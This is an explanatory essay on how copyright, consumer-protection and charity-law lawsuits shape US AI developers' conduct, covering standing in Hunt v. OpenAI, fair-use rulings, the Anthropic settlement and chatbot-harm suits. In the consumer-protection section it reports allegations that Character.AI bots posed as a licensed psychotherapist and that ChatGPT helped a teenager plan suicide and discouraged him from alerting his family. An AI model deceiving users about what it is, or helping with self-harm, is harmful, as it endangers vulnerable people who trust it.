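# Strategic lawsuits as a tool of AI governance: copyright, consumer protection and charitable trust

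## How a lawsuit can change an AI developer's conduct, and how that differs from a statute

Impact litigation, also called strategic litigation, means choosing and running a lawsuit to change a rule or an industry's conduct, beyond securing the plaintiff's own remedy. American civil-rights and environmental groups have long worked this way. Earthjustice, a nonprofit environmental law firm, describes its business as taking on high-stakes cases whose precedents will have a lasting effect. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, plaintiffs have begun to use the same method against AI developers.

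Lawsuits against AI developers in the United States are mainly of three kinds. Authors, artists and publishers sue over the copying of their work to train AI models. Families and state officials sue over harm from chatbots and over what companies told the public about safety. Others have challenged OpenAI's corporate restructuring, arguing that the company held its assets for a charitable purpose. None of these plaintiffs had to wait for a new law, because copyright, consumer protection and charity law long predate chatbots.

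A legislature passes a statute in advance to cover every company that fits its definition, and the statute can require precautions before anyone has been harmed. A court can act only once someone sues. It then decides that plaintiff's dispute, and makes rules for everyone else largely as a by-product.

### Who brings the suits

Rights holders sued early and in large numbers. Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, cites a count of 105 copyright suits against AI companies. Bereaved families sued later, often with an advocacy group's support. Tech Justice Law writes in *Ensuring AI Safety* that it filed the first wrongful-death case against a chatbot company, Character.AI, for Megan Garcia in the fall of 2024. State attorneys general, who enforce consumer-protection law and supervise charities, sue on the public's behalf. Florida's attorney general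 sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, alleging deceptive practices in the launch of ChatGPT, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions From the Trump Administration*.

Rivals also sue, and their motives are harder to judge. Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of poaching engineers to get its trade secrets. In June 2026 a federal judge permanently dismissed the case because asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026). That was a commercial dispute, hardly impact litigation. Musk's other suit against OpenAI did raise a question of public interest, whatever he hoped to gain from it. A jury had rejected that suit four weeks before the xAI ruling (NY Daily Record, 2026).

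Tyler Whitmer, a commercial litigator for more than fifteen years, runs Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that started in 2024 and concentrates on catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, announcing the talk *Impact Litigation for Safe AI* (2026), called it the first impact-litigation nonprofit devoted to the safe development of AI. So far LASST has worked largely through other people's cases. It helped write an amicus brief (a submission from a non-party) for the advocacy group Encode in Musk's suit, and it helped organise letters to two attorneys general about OpenAI's restructuring. It also tracks rulings for useful openings and files public-records requests. It found from xAI's corporate filings that the company was no longer a public benefit corporation (a company committed to a public purpose alongside profit),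 although xAI had told at least one court that it was.

Groups worried about future catastrophe probably take this indirect approach partly because they seldom have an injury of their own to sue over.

### What a suit can do to a developer

The most direct remedy is an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. It can also be quick, because a court can issue a preliminary injunction that holds while the case goes on. The AI developer Anthropic won one after the Department of Defense labelled it a supply-chain risk, though in that case the developer was the plaintiff.

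Damages work more slowly, by making companies expect to pay for harm. Economists of law treat tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, as a kind of regulation because a company that must pay for the harm it causes has reason to prevent it. Scholars disagree about how much AI governance should rely on tort law. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, examined what tort law can do for the most advanced systems before and after regulation arrives. Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, read them as giving it a "gap-filler" role and replied that liability directly addresses the core policy problem. The threat of damages is weaker for the most extreme harms, since no company can pay more than it owns.

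Many suits end in a settlement, as when Character.AI and Google settled in January 2026 with the family of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide. The parties can agree to changes that no court would have ordered. A settlement binds only those who sign it and sets no precedent, but other companies take note. For example, a federal agency sued iTutorGroup over hiring software that screened out older applicants, and the case settled. Employers learned from the case that they are responsible for what their software does, according to *America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

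In discovery, each side can compel the other to hand over documents, data and testimony, which can hurt even a company that goes on to win. In the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, the parties have fought over training data and millions of users' conversations. Those users are not parties to the case, and The Regulatory Review's *The Procedural Frontier of AI Litigation* (2025) reports scholars' concern that orders to preserve chat logs conflict with what users expect when they delete a chat. Companies can also avoid a demand for information. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a libel suit, OpenAI tried to move the case from state to federal court, and the federal judge ordered it to name every member of one of its corporate entities. OpenAI withdrew its request and returned to state court.

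That episode comes from Alicia Solow-Niederman's *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* (2024), an essay in a Columbia law journal that treats AI lawsuits as a form of regulation. The clearest example is precedent. An appeals court's ruling binds the trial courts below it, and company lawyers can infer what they can probably get away with even from a trial judge's opinion, which binds no other judge. Solow-Niederman expected developers to read a favourable copyright ruling as a "permission slip" to collect similar data, whether or not the ruling covered what they were doing.

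Lawsuits also put pressure on legislators. Karla Ortiz, a named plaintiff in a suit against the image-generator company Stability AI, testified before a Senate subcommittee in 2023. In the Axios article *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does*, the physicist and AI safety campaigner Max Tegmark said the chatbot death cases could lead to required testing for specific harms and could break "the taboo that AI must always be unregulated." Lawsuits have prompted legislation before. Congress wrote Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post, in response to two early court cases. A single appeals court then established the interpretation that judges still follow.

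### Standing, and *Hunt v. OpenAI*

A plaintiff can do none of this without standing, which requires either a concrete injury of their own or a legal right to enforce the duty in question. Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI-safety advocate in Hawaii, learned how restrictive this requirement is.

Hunt had spent two years urging Hawaii's legislators to create an Office of AI Safety, but the bills died early. "I'm at the end of my rope," he wrote in *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, an essay for Scientific American. In May 2025 he asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company could show that it had adequate safety measures. He mostly wanted OpenAI to keep its earlier promises, such as devoting 20 percent of its resources to safety research. He brought five claims under state law: public nuisance, breach of the public trust, defective design, failure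 to warn and negligent design.

On September 17, 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the complaint in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc.* A plaintiff in federal court must show that they have a concrete, personal injury that is actual or imminent, that the defendant's conduct caused it, and that the court's order would probably remedy it. The court found that Hunt had not shown such an injury. His complaint said that jobs "could face" disruption and that AI systems "may misappropriate" Hawaiian culture, but Supreme Court precedent requires a threatened injury to be "certainly impending". The harms were also not particular to Hunt, because every resident of Hawaii faced them equally.

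He had argued that his expertise and years of advocacy set him apart, and that Hawaii's supreme court accepts such grounds for standing. The federal court answered that the federal test is stricter and that expertise does not give a plaintiff a personal stake. It cited a California judge who told plaintiffs they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting" when dismissing their earlier suit about AI's dangers to humanity.

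Hunt also failed to show that his remedy would remove the dangers he described, because other companies could go on offering comparable systems in Hawaii if the court shut out OpenAI alone. Anyone who sues one developer to reduce an industry-wide risk faces this difficulty. Hunt cited *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the 2007 case in which the Supreme Court let a state challenge federal inaction on greenhouse gases even though the effect on warming was uncertain. The court replied that a statute had authorised that kind of challenge, and that no statute gave Hunt a comparable right.

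The ruling was narrow. The court did not decide whether ChatGPT is safe, though it noted that OpenAI did not appear to dispute that AI carries certain risks. It also did not address OpenAI's argument that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president. It rejected the public-trust claim outright because that doctrine binds the state and its agencies, not private companies, but it gave Hunt until October 8 to rewrite his other claims. He filed an amended complaint and again asked for an order against the use of AI in the state. The judge told OpenAI to respond, as Law360 reported in *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025).

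Plaintiffs can lack standing even when they sue under a statute. The news publishers Raw Story and AlterNet sued OpenAI under a federal copyright statute, and a court dismissed their case for lack of standing, as the law firm Loeb & Loeb notes in *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024). Plaintiffs who can show that their book was copied or their child died are in a far stronger position. Attorneys general are too, because their office gives them the right to enforce state law, and they can do so in state courts, where the federal standing test does not apply.

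### The argument for courts

Courts can apply existing law to AI now, without a majority in any legislature, which matters most when legislators are deadlocked. Some of that law also deliberately leaves room for new technology. When Congress wrote fair use, the defence that permits some unlicensed copying, into the Copyright Act of 1976, the House report said that courts must be free to adapt it case by case.

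Solow-Niederman adds that a real dispute ties the argument to specific facts. A judge can ask which parts of a particular book a company copied, and for what purpose, rather than speculate about the future of artistic work. A court can also force parties to disclose facts that legislators may then use. If a case reveals that a developer never checked its training data for copyrighted works, lawmakers know to require that check of other developers.

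### The argument against

Wilf-Townsend, who teaches law at Georgetown, thinks the courts are too slow for such lawsuits to work well, and that their slowness changes the results. His main example is the *New York Times* case. The newspaper sued in 2023. By May 2026 the docket, the court's running list of filings, had passed 1,300 entries, and the trial court was still far from a decision. In the first months of 2026 the case moved from entry 1,082, a request for output logs from Microsoft's Copilot, to entry 1,266, a letter about an expert's deposition. In roughly the same period Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion. The capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned for 2026 would rank 25th in the world if it were a national economy.

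He argues that judges notice such sums. Most of the open legal questions could go either way, and a judge with that much discretion will be reluctant to use it to wreck an industry that so many people have come to rely on. Delay has therefore "loaded the dice" in the industry's favor. He points out that the one copyright ruling that proved expensive for an AI company, which led to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, was based on piracy and did not restrict training itself. He expects the Supreme Court to stay out of such cases for as long as it can.

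The docket proves that the courts are slow. The claim that money has swayed anyone is an inference, because a judge who sincerely believed that training is fair use would have written the same narrow ruling. Wilf-Townsend grants that delay can hurt AI companies too, since a hospital unsure of its liability may put off adopting a useful tool, and Anthropic would have suffered badly if its case against the Department of Defense had moved at the usual pace. His argument also applies mainly to final judgments, while discovery and settlement affect developers' conduct years earlier.

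He directs most of his proposed remedies at legislators. He wants agency rules and enforcement, bright-line liability rules or clear safe harbours, competent outside auditors, and procedures that speed up cases. He adds that judges can already move faster and should weigh the value of an early answer against that of a fuller record.

Solow-Niederman worries about the quality of the law that cases produce. The facts of an early case may be unusual. In Getty Images' suit against Stability AI, the complaint showed a generated picture of footballers with merged arms, an unnaturally bent leg and a blurred Getty watermark. The watermark matters for the trademark claim, but it could easily influence a judge's view of the copyright claim, and the resulting rule would also apply to companies whose products don't reproduce watermarks. The early plaintiffs were also similar to one another. Many were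 established authors, artists or large companies, and most had sued in the Northern District of California. People with privacy complaints tend to lose unless they can describe the injury in concrete terms. She nonetheless recommends more litigation, from a wider range of plaintiffs, with narrow rulings from the first judges to face a new question. She regards courts and legislatures as complements.

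The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, objects more narrowly to new AI statutes that would let private lawyers sue without proof that anyone was harmed (Goldberg and Hansen 2025, *New PPI Report Warns*). Goldberg and Hansen cite the federal law on unwanted telephone calls and Illinois's law on biometric data, under which, they say, lawyers have turned technical violations into enormous payouts. They would leave enforcement to state attorneys general, but they accept that injured people should be able to sue for compensation. Their objection therefore hardly applies to the authors and families now in court. However, their proposal would deny someone like Hunt the statutory right he lacked and make enforcement depend on the budget and politics of one elected official's office.

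### Where legislation stands

Legislatures have not been quick either. In September 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Akul Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The Senate had three AI bills and no timetable for a vote on any of them, according to Ana-Maria Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

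By early December Congress had three more ambitious proposals for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only one of the three with a Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would give the courts more to do. Most of its provisions would take effect only after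 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have barred states from regulating model development for three years, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

California, New York and Illinois have gone further by enacting frontier AI laws. These laws apply to every developer above a threshold, including those that nobody has sued. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents. It leaves civil penalties to the attorney general, much as Goldberg and Hansen would prefer. The frameworks are public from the start, whereas protective orders often keep material obtained in discovery confidential. But the incident reports go to California's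 Office of Emergency Services, and the state's public-records law does not cover them.

Statutes also end up in court. xAI has challenged another California statute, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The company says this violates its freedom of speech. A federal judge refused to block the law while the case proceeds, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In July 2026, LASST and a coalition of advocacy groups and scholars filed a brief in that appeal defending the law and comparing the summaries to ingredient labels. The Ninth Circuit's decision will be the first by a federal appeals court on whether a state may require such disclosure.

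## Copyright suits over training data

Training a language model requires copying text. Developers download or scan books and articles, store them, and run further copies through the model during training. American copyright law gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to reproduce it, so each unlicensed copy infringes unless the developer has a defence. An author therefore has to show only that the company copied the book, not that its chatbot repeats it.

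Developers rely on fair use as a defense. Klehr's *Delaware Federal Court Rejects an AI Company's Fair Use Defense*, a law firm's note on one of the rulings below, lists the four factors courts weigh: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the copied work; how much of it the defendant took; and the effect on the work's value or potential market. The effect on value or market matters most, followed by the purpose and character of the use. To assess purpose and character, judges ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose instead of standing in for the original.

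These suits have multiplied quickly. Stewart Baker (2025), in *Anthropic's Settlement Shows the U.S. Can't Afford AI Copyright Lawsuits*, put the number at forty in September 2025. A tracking chart, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), showed 138 by August 29, 2026. The chart is broad enough to include Google's suit against the scraping company SerpApi and a record label's suit against the pirate library Anna's Archive, neither of which targets an AI developer. In most of the other suits, no judge has yet addressed fair use.

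### Three rulings that disagree about market harm

Two judges on the federal court in San Francisco ruled on fair use within days of each other in June 2025. Both ruled by summary judgment, which lets a court decide without a trial when the material facts are not in dispute.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the training of the chatbot Claude. Judge William Alsup ruled that training on their books was fair use. He also approved of Anthropic buying print books, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages. But he found that the company had violated the authors' rights by saving more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library", whether or not it would ever train on them. Baker reads Alsup as holding that copying for training is "always" fair use, but this goes too far. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books, so Alsup did not have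 to decide how that would affect the case.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria made clear that he ruled for Meta reluctantly. The plaintiffs, a group of authors, argued that Meta's model could repeat snippets of their books and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. He called both arguments "clear losers". He was far more impressed by a third argument, that a model trained on books can produce endless competing books, which could ruin the market for the originals without copying a sentence from them. Chhabria thought this theory of market dilution would often defeat fair use, but the plaintiffs had offered almost no evidence for it. Meta won, he wrote, because "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments and failed to develop a record". His comments on dilution were not necessary to the result, so they are only a strong hint to future plaintiffs. Judge Alsup had rejected the same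 theory two days earlier, comparing it to a complaint that schools teach children to write well.

In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the startup Ross wanted to build an AI search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short statements of the legal points in a judgment. Ross's contractor turned thousands of these headnotes into questions for about 25,000 training memos. Judge Stephanos Bibas at first left Ross's fair use defense to a jury, but in February 2025 he rejected the defense and ruled for Thomson Reuters over 2,243 headnotes. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) reported that he counted harm to a potential market for AI training data, whether or not Thomson Reuters had used the data for its own tools.

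Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost licensing fees as market harm, with good reason. A developer that copies without paying always deprives the owner of the fee it might have paid. Treating that fee as market harm assumes that the owner was entitled to it, which is what the court is supposed to decide.

The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld Bibas's ruling on September 29, 2026. In the opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to their original one, advertised itself against Westlaw and won over some of Westlaw's customers. The judge also noted that Ross's system was not generative AI, because it only returned passages from existing judgments.

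Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties in other AI cases to test it almost at once. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the ruling is a bad sign for those defendants. Critics include Authors Alliance, whose *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. The ruling poses the greatest risk to developers whose products compete directly with their sources, for example by summarising the day's news. A developer of a general chatbot can argue that its product writes new text for purposes the sources never served.

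The ruling binds only trial courts within the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, but most of the large AI cases are in California and New York. Ross has also asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports.

### Why Anthropic paid $1.5 billion after winning on training

Copyright owners who registered their works in time can claim statutory damages, a sum for each work that they can recover without proving loss. The Copyright Act sets the range at $750 to $30,000 per work, and a court can award up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Alsup had also let the authors sue as a class, on behalf of everyone in the same position, so the potential damages grew with the number of works in the class. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books, according to AP (2026).

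| Award per book | Total for 482,000 books |
|---|---|
| $750, the statutory minimum | $361.5 million |
| About $3,100, the settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000, the maximum without wilfulness | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $72.3 billion |

Alsup had already found that the pirated library was unlawful, and a trial due in December 2025 was to set the damages. If the jury could have chosen only the lowest or the highest possible award, a 1.6 percent chance of the highest would have been enough to make the expected award equal to the settlement. The highest award would have been about eight times Anthropic's annualised revenue at the start of 2026. A company facing that risk will pay a good deal to avoid trial, even if it thinks an appeals court would probably side with it.

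Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) put the possible damages at a larger figure, in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and Baker mentions an estimate of $1 trillion. The $1 trillion estimate is roughly $150,000 for each of 7 million pirated files. It assumes that every file was a separate work whose owner could claim, but the final list of books was far shorter.

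The authors had reasons to settle too. A jury could have awarded them the minimum, a quarter of what they got, and an appeal could have left them with nothing. When some class members objected that the sum was too small, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over after Alsup retired, called their complaints "not grounded in a realistic assessment" of the risks of a trial.

She gave final approval on July 20, 2026. Pawlak's *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (2026) reports that she overruled all 53 objections and that owners had claimed 91.3 percent of the works. The owners who opted out numbered 350, removing 1,802 works, fewer than 0.4 percent of the total, and some of those owners are now suing Anthropic separately. The judge cut the lawyers' fees from the requested $187.5 million to about $101 million. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports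 several appeals, but the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement site scheduled the first payments, about 70 percent of each award, for the week of November 23.

Besides payment, the agreement required Anthropic to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries. The agreement released the company only from claims over past conduct, and authors remained free to sue over Claude's output. Anthropic did not have to retrain Claude, buy licences for future training or disclose what else it had trained on.

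After the settlement was approved, Anthropic's deputy general counsel said that Alsup's ruling on training "remains the law today". That description favors the company, because the ruling came from one trial judge and the settlement ended the authors' chance to appeal it. Charles Graeber, one of the three named plaintiffs, told NPR that he was proud of the result but hesitated to call it an all-out win (*Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, 2026).

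### *New York Times v. OpenAI*

The next important ruling will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 a judicial panel combined a dozen such cases and sent them to Stein. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide fair use without a trial (Hendrix 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from the works and do not reproduce them. The publishers call the training unlicensed copying that yields competing products.

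The news publishers filed a 76-page opposition on October 23. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), they challenge both training and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chatbot fetches articles when a user asks a question and draws on them to answer. The publishers also deny that putting articles online gave the companies an implied licence to copy them.

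The Justice Department has sided with the developers, telling Stein that training on copyrighted texts should not expose them to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The department's view carries weight but does not bind him. Ross cited a department statement in its appeal, and the Third Circuit still ruled against Ross.

On October 30 OpenAI published extracts from 20 briefs that supported it, including the US government's. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, notes that OpenAI left out the brief of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supported neither side. Wikimedia thinks that training was likely fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not. Stein could easily take that middle course. It would leave the models intact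 and make developers pay for a continuing service, which is closer to what newspapers sell.

Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs on November 6. No ruling had been reported by early December.

The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. If the court counted each work separately, the minimum statutory damages would be $8.1 billion and the maximum for wilful infringement would be $1.6 trillion. Few companies would want a jury to choose an amount in that range, so a ruling against OpenAI on fair use would probably lead to a settlement much larger than Anthropic's.

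### Effects on how developers get data

The suits have made piracy more expensive. Anthropic paid about $3,100 for each pirated book, while a used copy costs a few dollars and Alsup had approved of buying and scanning. Developers therefore have a financial reason to buy books rather than pirate them. Anthropic had already turned to buying before the authors sued it. In February 2024, when authors had been suing its competitors for months, it hired a former Google Books executive to acquire books in bulk.

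Licensing has grown as well. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that generally supports the developers on fair use, described a $2.5 billion market for training data, with deals between developers and owners such as Reddit and the *Wall Street Journal*. It wrote that developers were signing as many deals as they could to stave off lawsuits. This was before the rulings of June 2025, so the fear of litigation was enough to prompt deals. Developers also have commercial reasons to pay, such as reliable access to fresh news, and nobody has measured how much of the market the lawsuits created.

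The deals can also work against the developers who sign them, because each one is evidence that a market for training data exists. If other courts follow Bibas, the loss of that market weighs against fair use. The Phoenix Center (2025), a think tank, supported Thomson Reuters in the Third Circuit, arguing that AI training is a legitimate licensing market.

The largest change has been in music. The three major record labels sued the song generators Suno and Udio in 2024. By August 2026, two had settled with Udio and one, Warner, had settled with Suno. When Warner settled in November 2025, the companies announced that Suno would retire its existing models once it had launched licensed ones. A court would have taken years to order this, and might never have done so.

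Copyright suits over training data don't make models safer. A chatbot trained on licensed books can give the same dangerous advice as one trained on stolen books, and the fair-use factors don't cover what a model might do to its users. The suits may have a small side benefit for privacy, since a developer that keeps its model from reciting copyrighted passages may also keep it from reciting private information. The *Times* complaint requested the destruction of models that incorporate the newspaper's work, a more drastic remedy than anything in the frontier AI laws. But a court would grant it because of the copying, and the company could then build an equally risky model from licensed text.

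### Objections: competition and national security

*Worried About AI Monopoly?* (Carrier and Slater, 2025) argues that compulsory licensing would strengthen the companies that many supporters of the lawsuits hope to weaken. No registry lists who owns every work, so the cost of finding and paying owners would fall hardest on small developers. Google and Meta can already train on what users post to their services, and Google has scanned 40 million books. Most of the fees would go to large media companies. Carrier and Slater calculate that if Stability AI had paid out its entire value of about $1 billion, the owners of its 2 billion training images would have received 50 cents per image. Even in *Bartz*, they expected authors to keep only about $1,500 per book. EFF also fears that only companies "with deep pockets" will be able to build AI.

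The results so far give this objection some support. Anthropic could afford to pay $1.5 billion. Ross, the defendant that lost in the appeals court, was a startup that had shut down in 2021, saying the lawsuit had made it impossible to raise money. The winner was the dominant company in its market. The objection is weaker against the ban on piracy. Carrier and Slater are right that every new entrant would have to scan millions of books for itself, but a business that is short of money ordinarily still has to pay for its materials.

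Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, objects on national security grounds. He argues that statutory damages bear no relation to the harm, which he puts at a couple of dollars in lost royalties per pirated book, and that they let lawyers extract settlements from companies with good defences. He adds that appeals could last into the 2030s while China trains on whatever data it likes. Wilf-Townsend also complains of delay, but he thinks it favours the industry. Baker wants the president to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for securing military supplies, to make copyright holders license their works at a price set by a single federal tribunal.

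Baker's criticism of the damages is persuasive. The top of the range is 200 times the bottom, which gives a jury little guidance, and Congress did not have millions of works in mind when it set the figures. His prediction that large payments would hold back American AI has less support so far. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than doubled in the months after it agreed to pay, and its larger rivals did not cut their spending plans. His plan also depends on an untested reading of the president's powers. The administration has so far taken the milder course of arguing for fair use in court.

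Rights holders reply that an industry this rich can pay for its materials as it pays for chips and electricity. Chhabria wrote similarly in *Kadrey* that if the works are as necessary as the companies say, the companies will find a way to compensate the owners. Lieff Cabraser's *Historic Anthropic Copyright Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) quotes Rachel Geman, one of the authors' lead lawyers, calling the settlement "just the start".

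### Legislation on training data

Congress has not decided whether training is fair use, so the question is before Stein. Members have proposed narrower measures. Senator Peter Welch's TRAIN Act would let copyright owners subpoena a developer's records to learn whether it had used their work. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would let owners sue companies that train on their works without consent. President Trump disagrees, saying that no AI programme can succeed if it has to pay for every article it learns from. California's AB 2013, the disclosure law that xAI is challenging, goes further than any federal law on the subject, but it gives authors no right to payment.

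The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. The permission covers only works to which the user has lawful access, much the same limit that Alsup set six years later. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required developers of general-purpose models to adopt a policy for respecting those reservations and to publish a summary of their training data.

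These rules cover every developer that offers such a model in the EU, and an author can refuse permission without hiring a lawyer. But disputes still reach court. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in song lyrics that its models had memorised, and it rejected the company's defence under the data-mining exception. The rules also provide no payment for works that developers copied before the owners knew to object. The published summaries need not name individual works, so a European author may still have to sue to find out whether a company used a particular book, and European courts offer nothing as broad as American discovery.

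## Consumer-protection suits over chatbots and safety claims

Plaintiffs who sue over harm to chatbot users rely mainly on consumer-protection and product-liability law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. Every state has a similar law that its attorney general can enforce, and in most states injured consumers can sue under it too.

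### What counts as deceptive or unfair

A company's statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A company can break this rule without having promised anything. But the test is awkward to apply to a general chatbot, because a court would have to weigh a small number of deaths against the product's everyday usefulness to hundreds of millions of people.

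Deception is often easier to prove. For more than two decades the FTC has treated privacy policies as promises and sued companies that broke them. The same reasoning could apply to safety claims. If a developer announced that it tests every model for dangerous abilities before release, then skipped the tests to meet a launch date, a regulator would have to prove only that the company misled customers about the testing, not that the model was dangerous. A judge with no technical training can compare a promise with what the company did.

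Consumer-protection suits over safety claims face two obstacles. Courts tend to dismiss vague boasts, such as a claim to care deeply about safety, as sales talk that no reasonable person relies on. The promise must also matter to consumers, and someone who uses a chatbot for recipes has probably never read its developer's policy on biological weapons. Holding companies liable for their safety promises also gives them a reason to promise less.

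No court appears to have held an AI developer liable for breaking a published safety promise. The closest examples are settlements over measurable claims. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies over the error rates it had advertised for an AI system it sold to hospitals for summarising patient records.

California's SB 53 avoids both obstacles for the largest developers. It requires them to publish a safety framework, so they cannot stay silent, and it forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow it. The attorney general does not have to show that any consumer read the framework.

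### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of such conversations. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google in federal court. Tech Justice Law helped bring the case, with support from the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns for safer technology design.

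According to Tech Policy Press, Garcia's claims included negligence, wrongful death, strict product liability and violations of Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm a defective product causes even if it took reasonable care. In the consumer-protection claim, Garcia alleged that the chatbots had posed as real people, including a licensed psychotherapist.

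Character.AI argued that its software was not a "product" and that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' words. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that she rejected the argument that strict liability cannot apply to software. She treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as a missing age check, rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

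Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbots' output as speech at that stage, but she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive that output (WUFT, 2025). The consumer-protection and wrongful-death claims survived, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). Conway dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She also kept Google in the case because Garcia had alleged that it was closely involved in developing the underlying model.

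A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway did not find that Character.AI had deceived anyone or caused Sewell's death. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman expected Conway's ruling to encourage more suits and thought early wins might offer "false hope". He also thought plaintiffs' lawyers might destroy the AI industry.

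The January 2026 settlement ended the case before trial, and no appeals court decided whether a chatbot is a product or whether its output is speech.

The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had helped their son plan his suicide and discouraged him from leaving a sign that his family might notice. OpenAI replied that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Both accounts could be true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline and then give harmful advice. Other families sued that November.

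The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is also suing over advice that ChatGPT allegedly gave the gunman. In a suit over the same shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Cases like these are harder to win than Garcia's because another person chose to commit the crime.

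### *Florida v. OpenAI*

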